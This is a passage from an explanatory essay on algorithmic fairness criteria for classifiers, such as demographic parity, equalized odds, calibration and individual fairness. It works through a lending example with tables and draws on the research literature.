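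They prove that if we're all equal, a procedure that treats the groups alike in its decisions can't discriminate. They define discrimination as a shift in the groups' positions relative to each other, between the qualities and the decisions, that is larger than shifts within each group can explain. In the core of the proof, the groups start within a small distance ε of each other and the decisions leave them within ε′. The distance between them therefore can't have changed by more than the larger of ε and ε′, however badly the measurements distorted it in between.

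The guarantee fails if the groups really differ. Suppose one group is better qualified and a biased test exaggerates its lead. Equal selection rates would remove the real lead along with the exaggeration. Friedler and colleagues count this as discrimination against the better-qualified group.

The classifier's own data usually can't show which assumption is true. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, point out that usually nobody can measure whether two groups really reoffend equally often. In the two-district example of the last section, an analyst with only the arrest records could not tell whether each district had 100 offenders and the two were policed unequally, or one had 100 and the other 50 and they were policed equally. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that people who choose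 different fairness measures often disagree more about such facts than about what fairness is.

"We're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim. On this reading, even if the groups differ today, the decision-maker should ignore the difference if it comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of their local school. Friedler and colleagues take this from the economist John Roemer, who asks at what point in life society should stop equalising opportunities and start holding people responsible for their own choices. A college that sees itself as a social equaliser might put that point after admission, while an airline hiring pilots would presumably put it before hiring.

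*The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, a later version of the argument, holds that a designer who leaves the training data alone still takes sides. A designer who accepts the data as given assumes that they contain no structural bias and that it would be just to reproduce them.

Even someone who believes that two populations are equal in ability should hesitate before applying parity to applicants, because applicants choose to apply. Suppose an employer hires 30% of its applicants from each of two groups, including 30 of 100 from group B. It then advertises widely among B and hires 60 of the 300 members who apply. The employer has doubled the number of people it hires from B, but B's selection rate has dropped to 20%. If the other group's rate is still 30%, the ratio between the two rates has fallen from 1 to 0.67, and the employer now fails the four-fifths rule, which it met before advertising.

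### Equal approval rates in the loan example

A lender that wanted equal approval rates could alter its training data, as the reweighing method does, or change its decisions directly. Suppose it raises approvals in group B from 300 to 600. It has already approved everyone in B who scores 0.8, so the additional 300 must come from the 700 who score 0.2. Those 700 have identical scores, so it chooses among them at random. Of the 300 it chooses, 60 would repay and 240 would not.

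| Group B, equal approval rates | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Refused | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

The selection rate is now 60% in both groups. B's true positive rate rises from 63.2% to 78.9%, so more of its creditworthy applicants get loans. But its precision falls from 80% to 50%, and its accuracy from 80% to 62%. A lender that wanted only to satisfy the four-fifths rule could stop at 480 approvals in B, where precision would be 57.5%.

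The lender could also reach parity by refusing 300 of the 600 people in A whom it now approves. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 30%, and nobody in B would be better off. Raising B's approvals and cutting A's would each add 240 mistakes and remove 60, so the lender has no financial reason to prefer either course if a bad loan and a lost customer cost the same, as the threshold of 0.5 implies. Any common rate between 30% and 60% produces the same net increase of 180 mistakes. All of these rates satisfy demographic parity, so a supporter who wants to help group B has to ask for more than parity.

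### Objections and replies

If the lender approved exactly the people who would repay, it would approve 560 in A and 380 in B, a ratio of 0.68. These decisions would contain no mistakes, but they would violate demographic parity and fail the four-fifths test. *Parity Measures*, a lecture from an online course on fairness, notes that a perfect classifier violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ.

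Supporters can answer that a classifier is only perfect relative to its labels. The classifier that copied the managers' ratings was also perfect, and it passed over half of the able people in B. This answer is good for hiring but weaker for loans, because a repayment is something the borrower did. Similarly, Bargh and colleagues find it realistic to assume objective labels for loan repayment but perhaps unrealistic for past hiring decisions. Even for loans, differing base rates explain only part of the lender's gap. Perfect foresight would leave a difference of 18 points, and the actual difference is 30. The other 12 points come from the lender's mistakes, which raise A's approvals above its base rate and lower B's below it.

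The objection is decisive when the classifier isn't used to allocate anything. For a program that classifies faces by sex, parity would mean labelling the same share of people as women in every racial group, regardless of how many women were in the photographs.

Another difficulty is that a company can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires this way, so that the people it takes from the second group perform worse and give that group a bad track record. This can happen without malice, as it did when our lender drew 300 names at random. Its records will now show that half of its borrowers in B default, compared with a fifth in A.

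One reply is that this shows only that parity is not enough, and that the lender should also check the quality of its choices. That is fair, but checking quality requires looking at outcomes, which gives up some of parity's main attraction. Bad labels can't distort parity because it doesn't use labels, but for the same reason it can't show whether the lender chose carefully. Fairlearn's guide draws the more modest conclusion that demographic parity may be useful for assessing a classifier but poorly suited as a training target.

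Finally, the extra loans may hurt the people they are meant to help. *Parity Measures* points out that a default damages the borrower's finances as well as the bank's. Of the 300 additional borrowers in B, 240 would default, so the policy would harm four borrowers for every one it helped.

How much this matters depends on what is being distributed. A job applicant who gets an interview but no offer has lost an afternoon, so equal interview rates are easier to defend than equal lending rates. A lender could also limit the damage from defaults by starting with smaller loans. The random approvals would also show whether B's scores were too low, but in our example the scores are accurate. A supporter of equal approval rates would therefore have to rely on the moral reading of "we're all equal" and explain why a loan that four out of five recipients can't repay is a good way to make up for an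 injustice.

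## The case for equal error rates

Supporters of equal error rates compare only people with the same outcome, whereas demographic parity compares whole groups, including the people who would default. In the loan example, an applicant who would repay has an 85.7% chance of approval in group A and a 63.2% chance in group B. It would be hard to persuade a good borrower in B that this gap is fair just because other people in B repay less often.

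Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned this complaint into two criteria. Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates across groups. Equalized odds means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. In symbols, equalized odds holds if

P(approved | outcome, group A) = P(approved | outcome, group B)

for both outcomes, "would repay" and "would not repay". Equal opportunity needs the equation to hold only for people who would repay.

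The lender meets neither criterion. Its false positive rate is 27.3% in A and 9.7% in B, so people who would default are nearly three times as likely to get a loan if they belong to A. Both kinds of mistake therefore favour A.

Fairlearn's guide recommends equal opportunity when a false negative does much more harm than a false positive, and equalized odds when the two matter about equally. If being selected is bad for a person, as when a court's software labels a defendant high-risk, the false positives are the people wronged, so ProPublica's journalists compared false positive rates.

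The main moral argument for equal error rates is that people with the same outcome, such as repaying a loan, have the same claim to approval. Under this criterion, a group with fewer good borrowers can fairly receive fewer loans. A classifier that made no mistakes would always meet the criterion, although it could fail demographic parity.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that the lender should bear the burden of uncertainty. Suppose, in the version of the example with missing data, that 300 people in B have no credit history and score 0.5. Without the rule, the lender refuses them all, and B's true positive rate is only 31.6%. Under equal opportunity, the lender makes the fewest mistakes by approving all 300, which adds no mistakes on balance because half would repay, and refusing enough people in A to match B's new rate of 71.1%. People in B who would repay are then more likely to be approved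 than they were when the lender had everyone's records. Hardt and colleagues expect this shift in burden to encourage the lender to collect better data. In this example, however, the rule weakens that incentive, because full credit histories would spare the lender 90 mistakes without the rule but only about 57 with it.

### Adjusting a finished classifier

Hardt and colleagues propose keeping the trained classifier and changing only how the lender turns its scores into decisions. To set this up, the lender needs each applicant's score, group and outcome from past cases.

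It starts by drawing a curve for each group, called the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) at every possible threshold. A threshold that nobody passes gives the point (0%, 0%), and one that everybody passes gives (100%, 100%). Our lender's classifier has only two scores, so each curve has a single corner between these endpoints, at (27.3%, 85.7%) for A and (9.7%, 63.2%) for B. The lender can reach any point on the straight lines from the corner to the endpoints by deciding some cases at random. For example, approving everyone who scores 0.8 and a random half of those who score 0.2 gives the point halfway between the corner and (100%, 100%).

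Equal opportunity requires the lender to pick a point at the same height on each group's curve. Equalized odds requires the same point for both groups, so the point can't lie above either curve. Many points qualify, but some are useless. In a mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues, a bank preselects 30% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, in each of two age groups. This satisfies equalized odds, but so would choosing 30% of each group at random. The last step is therefore to pick the qualifying point that costs the lender least.

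With a finely graded score, equal opportunity needs only a separate threshold for each group. Equalized odds usually also needs some random decisions, because the groups' ROC curves may not cross at a useful point. The method also works on a classifier that gives only a yes or a no. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) explains that the lender then sets four probabilities of final approval, one for each combination of group and original answer.

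Hardt and colleagues prove that if a classifier trained without regard to fairness produces the best possible scores, correcting it later yields a classifier that performs at least as well as any other that meets the criterion.

They tried the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed a lender that profits only from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of avoiding serious arrears on all their accounts. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit because the lender had to classify every group as badly as the one whose scores were least informative.

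Adjusting thresholds can also make a disparity worse when it is small to begin with. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested the approach with demographic parity as the goal. In an agricultural application, the adjustment widened the gap in selection rates from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points.

### Equal error rates in the loan example

Suppose again that a bad loan and a lost customer cost the lender the same. The lender can reach equal opportunity by raising B's true positive rate to 85.7% or by lowering A's to 63.2%. Raising B's rate means approving about 429 more people who score 0.2, of whom 343 would default, which adds a net 257 mistakes. Lowering A's rate means refusing about 158 people who score 0.8, chosen at random, of whom about 126 would have repaid, which adds a net 95 mistakes. The lender therefore lowers A's rate, which does not benefit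 anyone in B.

Equalized odds costs the lender least where the two groups' ROC curves cross, at a true positive rate of about 68.0% and a false positive rate of about 21.6%. To reach that point, the lender approves 476 of the 600 people in A who score 0.8. In B, it approves all 300 who score 0.8 and 93 of the 700 who score 0.2.

| | Original decisions | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
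| Selection rate, A | 60% | 44.2% | 47.6% |
| Selection rate, B | 30% | 30% | 39.3% |
| True positive rate, A | 85.7% | 63.2% | 68.0% |
| True positive rate, B | 63.2% | 63.2% | 68.0% |
| False positive rate, A | 27.3% | 20.1% | 21.6% |
| False positive rate, B | 9.7% | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| Good borrowers approved, both groups | 720 | 594 | 640 |
| Mistakes, both groups | 400 | 495 | 530 |

Both versions make fewer mistakes than the 580 under demographic parity. Oddly, the stricter criterion helps B more, although 74 of the 93 additional borrowers there would default.

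### Trusting the labels

Error rates are only as reliable as the labels they are measured against, so the classifier that copied biased managers' ratings would satisfy equalized odds. *Classification* replies that bad labels are a problem for supervised learning in general, and that if nobody can agree on an adequate label, it may be right not to use a classifier. This is true, but an employer who uses one anyway can't detect the bias in the labels by checking that error rates are equal.

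Lenders also can't calculate a true positive rate from their own records, which don't show which refused applicants would have repaid. The credit-score study partly avoided this problem because it counted defaults on any of a person's accounts.

### Levelling down

In the equal opportunity version of the example, 126 good borrowers lose their loans and nobody gains one. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many of them see it as a reason to doubt that equality is valuable in itself. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that levelling down is a predictable result of measuring fairness only by the gap between groups, since harming the better-off group closes the gap just as well as helping the other one.

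This does not happen in every case. If group B had 100 applicants instead of 1,000, in the same proportions, raising B's rate would cost the lender less than lowering A's. The same is true in the original example if turning away a good borrower costs twice as much as a bad loan. But raising B's rate brings back the problem with equal approval rates, because four out of five of the extra borrowers would default.

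The argument also changes when loans are limited. Suppose the lender has money for exactly 900 loans, the number it makes now. Equal opportunity would then move 115 loans from A to B and bring both true positive rates to 69.2%. A's losses would now make B's gains possible, but 92 good borrowers in A would lose loans so that 23 in B could get them. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) compares equal opportunity with a rule that does as much as possible for the worst-off group. When places are limited, the two rules are equivalent if base rates are equal, but otherwise equal opportunity gives more to the group with the higher base rate.

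In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for reducing bias on tabular data about income, credit, reoffending and similar outcomes. One group's gains mostly came with the other's losses, whereas earlier studies of image and language tasks had found levelling down. One of the eight methods, the equalized odds adjustment, significantly lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate in 19 of 32 tasks, and it raised the disadvantaged group's in 14 and lowered it in three. On average, the advantaged group's rate fell by 4.3 percentage points and the disadvantaged group's rose by 2.5, so the result was slightly worse than the "zero-sum" trade-off Chen and colleagues describe.

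The results for images are worse. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 methods with a carefully tuned ordinary model on seven sets of images. In 39 of the 90 combinations they tested, performance was worse for both groups than under the ordinary model. Most of these methods change the training rather than the thresholds, so this isn't direct evidence against the method of Hardt and colleagues. The best-performing method, which was not designed for fairness, randomly distorts the training images to make them more varied. It harmed neither group on any of the seven sets, but it slightly widened the gap between the groups on five of them, so someone who looked only at the gap would have rejected it.

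Levelling down also occurs outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed its advertising system to show ads for opportunities more evenly across groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement measured differences between groups and set no minimum for the total number of people who saw the ads.

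One weakness of equal opportunity is that it does not account for false positives. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines a system that warns university advisers about students who are falling behind. A positive prediction means that a student is on track. Adjusting the system for equal opportunity raised the true positive rates for men and women above 99%, but did so by marking nearly everyone as on track. The share of struggling women whom the system missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. Equalized odds would not necessarily have prevented this, since a system that marks everyone as on track also satisfies it.

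Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. If the lender had to approve at least 70% of good borrowers in each group, A would keep its 85.7% and nobody in it would lose a loan. B would get 130 more loans, of which 26 would go to people who repay. A gap of nearly 16 points would remain, and someone would have to justify the figure of 70%.

### Using the protected attribute

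Under equalized odds, the lender refuses 124 people in group A who score 0.8 while approving 93 in group B who score 0.2. It can do this only if it knows each applicant's group, and treating people differently because of their group looks like disparate treatment.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, show that this difficulty also arises with methods other than adjusting thresholds after training. They prove that for a wide range of fairness measures, the best available trade-offs between fairness and the decision-maker's interests always amount to group-specific thresholds, whatever technique produces them. They also examined a training algorithm without access to the protected attribute. As it reduced the gap in selection rates, it in effect lowered the threshold for one group and raised it for the other, presumably by using proxies. They call this a single anecdotal observation,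 but it suggests that hiding the attribute may only make the different thresholds harder to see.

Group membership can also influence the decision after the classifier has made its recommendation. Suppose a loan officer sees the adjusted recommendation and the applicant's group. Among applicants recommended for approval under equalized odds, 80% in group A would repay but only 66% in group B. An officer who wants at least a 70% chance of repayment therefore has a reason to follow these recommendations for A and ignore them for B. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2019) proves that a classifier satisfying equalized odds gives some rational decision-makers a reason to discriminate, unless base rates are nearly equal or the features allow perfect prediction.

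### Different risks, different error rates

The lender's original error rates differed, even though it applied one threshold to accurate scores, because more people in A score 0.8. Equal base rates would not be enough to remove this gap. A third group of 1,000 people who all score 0.56 would have the same base rate as A, but the lender would approve everyone in it, so its true and false positive rates would both be 100%. Critics conclude that error rates mostly reflect how risk is spread within a group and are a poor guide to whether the lender has treated anyone unfairly.

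*Classification* argues that unequal error rates still show who is harmed by mistakes. The 140 good borrowers in B whom the lender refuses score 0.2 only because the lender's features can't distinguish them from people who would default, and better features might. This is a good reason to measure error rates, but a weaker reason to equalize them when no better features exist.

A lender can't tell from the statistics alone which situation it is in. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two cases. In one, the score draws on something like the language an applicant speaks at home, which helps predict repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. In the other, the score is based on wealth, which affects repayment directly but differs between groups. Most people would object more to the first score, yet the scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same statistics in both cases. Hardt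 and colleagues therefore treat unequal error rates as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of unfairness.

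## The case for one standard: calibrated scores and a single threshold

Many critics of equal error rates think a lender should estimate each applicant's chance of repaying as accurately as it can and hold everyone to the same threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argued for this policy in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, and Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) developed the argument in a longer paper with the same title. Equal error rates compare people with the same outcome, which nobody knows when the lender decides, whereas a single threshold compares people with the same estimated risk.

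### What a score means in each group

The policy makes sense only if a score means the same thing whoever receives it. Calibration within groups is the requirement that, in every group, people given a score of *s* have the outcome with frequency *s*:

P(would repay | score = *s*, group A) = P(would repay | score = *s*, group B) = *s*

Our lender's scores meet this requirement. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) points out that if scores are not calibrated, the same cut-off amounts to different effective thresholds for different groups.

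Predictive parity, a similar requirement for decisions instead of scores, means equal precision across groups. The lender meets it too, since 80% of approved applicants repay in each group. In each group, 20% of refused applicants would have repaid. When both rates are equal across groups, a loan officer who sees the recommendation gains nothing by also looking at the applicant's group. Morgan and Pass note that this follows from a 1951 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. But under equalized odds, the officer had a reason to follow the recommendations for A and ignore them for B.

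Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity. If the scores are calibrated in the third group from the last section, whose members all score 0.56, the lender's precision there is 56%, compared with 80% in the other two groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore reject predictive parity as a standard, along with equal error rates. They think calibration is generally desirable, but mostly as a by-product of estimating risk well.

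Calibration is often easy to achieve. *Classification* describes how a standard learning method was used to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. Without any adjustment for fairness, the scores were close to calibrated for men and women and for the three largest racial groups. A law that required calibration might therefore change little. Morgan and Pass regard calibration as a measure of accuracy rather than fairness.

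### Why one threshold earns the most

Suppose a lender gains one unit when a loan is repaid and loses one when the borrower defaults. A loan to someone with score *s* then has an expected gain of *s* − (1 − *s*), which is positive whenever *s* is above 0.5. On average, the lender gains 0.6 units from each person who scores 0.8 and loses 0.6 on each person who scores 0.2. Approving all 900 people who score 0.8 and no one else has an expected yield of 540 units. This is the highest possible with these scores, because each refusal of someone who scores 0.8 or approval of someone who scores 0.2 would lower the total by 0.6.

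The fairness criteria of the last two sections all cost something by this measure:

| Policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 540 |
| Equal opportunity | 445 |
| Equalized odds | 410 |
| Equal approval rates | 360 |

A single threshold also protects individual applicants from being refused while someone less likely to repay is approved. Under equalized odds, the lender refuses 124 people in A who score 0.8 and approves 93 in B who score 0.2. Each of the 124 could complain that the lender approved someone only a quarter as likely to repay.

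The case for a single threshold is strongest when the decision-maker and the person want the same thing, as in medical screening. A diabetes test involves some time and discomfort, while a missed diagnosis delays treatment. If the benefit of early treatment is 50 times the burden of the test, patients should take the test when their risk is above 2%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated risks from a survey of about 15,000 American adults and applied a recommended threshold of 1.5%. At that threshold, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. To screen 75% of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for White patients. Some Asian patients at relatively high risk would then miss a test they needed, and some White patients at low risk would take an unnecessary one.

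When places are limited, the equivalent policy is to rank everyone by score and fill the places from the top. Corbett-Davies and colleagues tried this on data that closely mirror the hospital records from the health study, with about 1,000 places for roughly 50,000 patients. They predicted which patients would be in the top tenth for medical costs. Ranking by that prediction enrolled 758 patients who turned out to have high costs, and 205 of those enrolled were Black. Requiring equal false negative rates, so that the programme missed the same share of high-cost patients in each racial group, reduced these numbers to 747 and 113.

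This happened because Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the ranking already missed fewer of them, and equalising error rates meant raising their threshold. Among women aged 25 to 34 the pattern was reversed, and equalising error rates enrolled more Black patients than ranking did. So the example does not show that equal error rates usually hurt a disadvantaged group. In our loan example, group B gets more loans under equalized odds than under a single threshold.

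### Why error rates differ without unfair treatment

A group's risk distribution is the share of its members at each level of risk. To see how much it affects error rates, we can keep the lender's scores and threshold fixed and vary only how many people in a group of 1,000 score 0.8.

| Number who score 0.8 | Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 30.8% | 2.7% |
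| 300 (group B) | 38% | 63.2% | 9.7% |
| 600 (group A) | 56% | 85.7% | 27.3% |
| 900 | 74% | 97.3% | 69.2% |

The false positive rate ranges from under 3% to almost 70%, although the lender treats everyone with the same score alike. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If risk varies smoothly within each group, then for almost every combination of risk distributions, the policy with the highest expected gain violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. Here "almost every" is a technical term meaning that exceptions exist but require an exact coincidence.

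Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. An error rate averages over people far from the threshold, but a double standard shows up among people close to it. An auditor who saw that only 56% of approved borrowers in the third group repaid, compared with 80% in the others, might wrongly conclude that the lender had been lax with that group. *Predictive Rate Parity* describes a better test, which checks whether people whose scores are exactly at the threshold have the same outcomes in each group.

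Hardt, Price and Srebro hoped that requiring equal error rates would encourage companies to collect better data on the groups they predict badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a higher false positive rate need not mean worse data. They estimated the risk of violent reoffending for defendants in Broward County, Florida. When they compared a defendant who reoffended with one of the same race who did not, the one who reoffended had the higher score 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among White defendants. The scores were therefore about equally informative for both groups, but the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. One way to close that gap was to make the scores of Black defendants less informative, until the 76% fell to 57%, where chance would give 50%. A company that cared only about the gap could therefore close it by using worse information.

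False positive rates can also fall when a group's situation gets worse. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 500 defendants from one group who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. The police then arrest another 500 people from this group for minor drug offences. None of them would reoffend, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate falls to 10%, but 500 more people have been arrested.

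### Leaving the protected attribute out

Some people instead take "one standard" to mean that a classifier should not use the protected attribute at all, so that two applicants who differ only in their group always get the same decision. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this blinding. Our lender meets both this standard and calibration, but with real data the two often conflict.

Blinding has clear legal appeal, because using the attribute looks like disparate treatment. American courts are especially suspicious of government policies that classify people by race or sex, and in 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. Blinding also appeals to the moral idea that people should not be penalized for what others in their group do. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mostly oppose blinding, but they accept that doctors and the public might misread race-specific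 risk scores as evidence of inherent differences between races, and that sex-specific scores could reduce trust in the courts.

But leaving the attribute out can make scores less accurate for a whole group. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, does not take sex into account, although women reoffend less often than men with similar records. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. A judge who detained everyone with a score of six or more would detain these women and release men who were about as likely to reoffend.

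Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women to avoid this. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that the state's Supreme Court accepted the practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016) because it made the scores more accurate. The defendant had objected on due process grounds, and the court did not decide whether the practice violated equal protection.

Race-blind diabetes scores have a similar flaw. Asian patients have diabetes more often than White patients of the same age and body mass index, so a model without race underestimates their risk. A 1.5% risk threshold then works like a 3% threshold for Asian patients and a 1% threshold for White patients.

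Supporters of blinding want to treat people with the same record alike, and supporters of a single threshold want to do so for people with the same risk, so each side can accuse the other of a double standard. The argument that using sex makes predictions more accurate helps women in court but can hurt them at work. The law forbids an employer to mark women down, even if it has sound statistics showing that they are more likely to leave the workforce. Anyone who wants to use sex in risk scores but not in hiring therefore needs a reason beyond accuracy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues sensibly recommend weighing the costs and benefits in each case, but that weighing is difficult and remains to be done.

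The effect of leaving out a protected attribute depends on what other information the model has. If the attribute adds nothing to the other features, leaving it out does not make the scores worse. For example, a model of health costs that didn't use race was still calibrated for Black and White patients. Leaving the attribute out may also change little if the model has good proxies for it. *Classification* notes that a program can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with very high accuracy.

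Using the attribute can also correct for prejudice in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college that relies on letters from schoolteachers, some of whom write weaker letters for students of one race. An algorithm given students' race may detect that these students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions for them. It could not detect this without data on race. The correction works only if the college grades are fair.

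### Redlining with calibrated scores

Calibration does not stop a lender from discriminating on purpose. In the earlier example, 80% of group A live in the north of the city and 80% of group B live in the south. Suppose that 62% of northerners and 32% of southerners would repay, whichever group they belong to, which matches the base rates of 56% for group A and 38% for group B. The lender deliberately ignores everything it knows about applicants except their address, and gives everyone in the north a score of 0.62 and everyone in the south 0.32.

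These scores are calibrated in both groups, and the lender applies one threshold of 0.5. It approves 800 people in A and 200 in B. Precision is 62% in each group, so predictive parity also holds. But the people it refuses in B include 160 whose original score was 0.8. If the original scores were accurate in each district, this is close to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods.

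Supporters of a single threshold reply that the lender broke their rule by not using its best estimate of each person's risk. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) builds this into its definition, which applies the threshold to people's underlying probabilities, not to whatever scores a company produces. The lender's conduct also reduces its expected gain from 540 units to 240. Economists call it taste-based discrimination when someone gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group.

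This is a good reply, but it means calibration can't show whether a lender has followed the rule. An auditor also has to know what information the lender ignored. Careless errors can have the same effect as deliberate discrimination. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues added errors to the age and body mass data for Asian patients, the model put 97% of them above the screening threshold instead of 81%, and its scores were still calibrated.

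The rule also doesn't cover information that a lender never collected, so a lender can refuse all 300 people in B who have no credit history and still follow it fully.

Kleinberg and colleagues think this kind of discrimination is easier to uncover in an algorithm than in a person. A manager accused of favouring men may lie about the reasons for a decision, or may not know them. With an algorithm, investigators can change one feature of an application and see whether the score changes. They can also check which data the builders supplied and which outcome they trained it to predict, all without reading the code. In the redlining case, they could retrain the model with the missing income and credit records and see how many more people in B it would approve.

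All this depends on companies keeping the training data and records of how they built the model, and letting investigators use them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

### Bad labels and existing inequality

A score can be calibrated only against the label in the data. The scores in the health study predicted cost. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs on average, but they were not equally sick.

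Corbett-Davies and Goel, who support a single threshold, call biased labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They advise looking for a less biased label and suggest that courts predict arrests for violent crime rather than for any crime, because the police are more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic people who commit drug offences than White people who do the same. For violent crime, the racial mix of people arrested is close to the mix that victims report. Lenders can find a suitable label more easily, since a missed payment is close to what they want to predict.

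Even with perfect labels, a single threshold passes on existing inequality. Group B's lower scores may come from worse schools or past discrimination in hiring, and the lender then gives B half as many loans. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination can cause real differences in risk. But they think that calling an algorithm unfair for measuring those differences accurately is misleading, and that changing the scores would not remove the differences.

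Better predictions can help disadvantaged groups without an adjustment for fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of New York bail decisions, which found that judges who detained only the riskiest defendants could in principle jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people would have gained the most, because they made up nine in ten jail inmates.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues want to separate the estimate of risk from the decision about what to do with it, and they do not insist on one threshold everywhere. A court might, for instance, set a higher threshold for detaining single parents because detaining them also harms their children. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, but they object to choosing those standards by equalising an error rate instead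 of asking what the loans would achieve.

In the loan example, such a policy would lend to people in B who score 0.2, of whom one in five repays. If a default still costs one unit, these loans are worthwhile only if each repaid loan is worth more than four units, instead of the one unit it earns the lender. A public lender might believe this if each repaid loan brought jobs to a poor neighbourhood. It would also have to count the harm that defaults do to borrowers, which would raise the required benefit further.

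## Two cases against group metrics: individual treatment and social structure

Demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration all compare averages across groups, and these averages can match even when a decision-maker treats individuals badly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering, while those in the rest of the population go into finance. A company that recruits only from finance, at the same rate in both groups, meets demographic parity but misses the minority's most talented students.

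Some critics of group metrics want a standard for how a classifier treats each person. Others think the problem lies in the institutions that use classifiers, and that no standard for the classifier's decisions can fix it.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues start from the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. To make it exact, they assume a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between any two applicants, from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose at hand to 1 for people who are as different as possible. The classifier *M* may use a lottery, so it gives each applicant a probability of approval. The rule, known as individual fairness, is

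D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, *D* is the difference between the two applicants' chances of approval. If the applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 90% chance of a loan, the other must have at least an 80% chance.

In the loan example, suppose a regulator uses the difference in scores as the distance. Two applicants with the same score must then have the same chance of a loan, whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds breaks this rule, because an applicant who scores 0.8 is certain to get a loan in group B but has a 79% chance in group A.

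The lender's single threshold also breaks the rule. Applicants who score 0.8 and 0.2 are 0.6 apart, but their chances of getting a loan, 1 and 0, differ by 1. The most profitable policy that obeys the rule is to refuse everyone who scores 0.2 and approve a random 60% of those who score 0.8. The expected gain falls from 540 units to 324. The lender turns away 360 people it would have approved, and nobody it would have refused gets a loan. If the regulator instead sets the distance between the two scores at 1, the lender's original decisions satisfy the rule.

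Dwork and colleagues also prove how large a gap between groups the rule allows. The limit is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for the group's make-up to match the other's. To match A, 30% of B would have to move from a score of 0.2 to 0.8, a distance of 0.6, so the limit is 30% × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. The lottery produces exactly this gap, with approval rates of 36% in A and 18% in B.

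Individual fairness therefore guarantees similar approval rates only if the groups are already similar. Dwork and colleagues warn that if nearly everyone in a minority has a low credit score and few others do, a lender could drive the minority away by showing hostile adverts to everyone with a low score. For such cases they suggest still using a group metric, by requiring demographic parity between the groups and keeping the similarity rule within each group.

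### Who sets the distance

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and the public to be free to debate and revise it. They admitted that justifying the distance was one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

Seemingly technical choices, such as how to scale the differences between people, can greatly affect how similarly they must be treated. In a hiring example, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) divides the difference between two applicants' experience by the largest difference in the data. If the largest difference is 20 years, a gap of five years counts as 0.25. If a new applicant raises the largest difference to 40 years, the same gap counts as 0.125, and the employer must treat the original two applicants more alike.

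*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal to use a human arbiter. But the lender's 2,000 applicants form almost two million pairs, and an arbiter could judge only a small sample of them. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method that learns the distance from a sample can guarantee that the rule holds for every pair.

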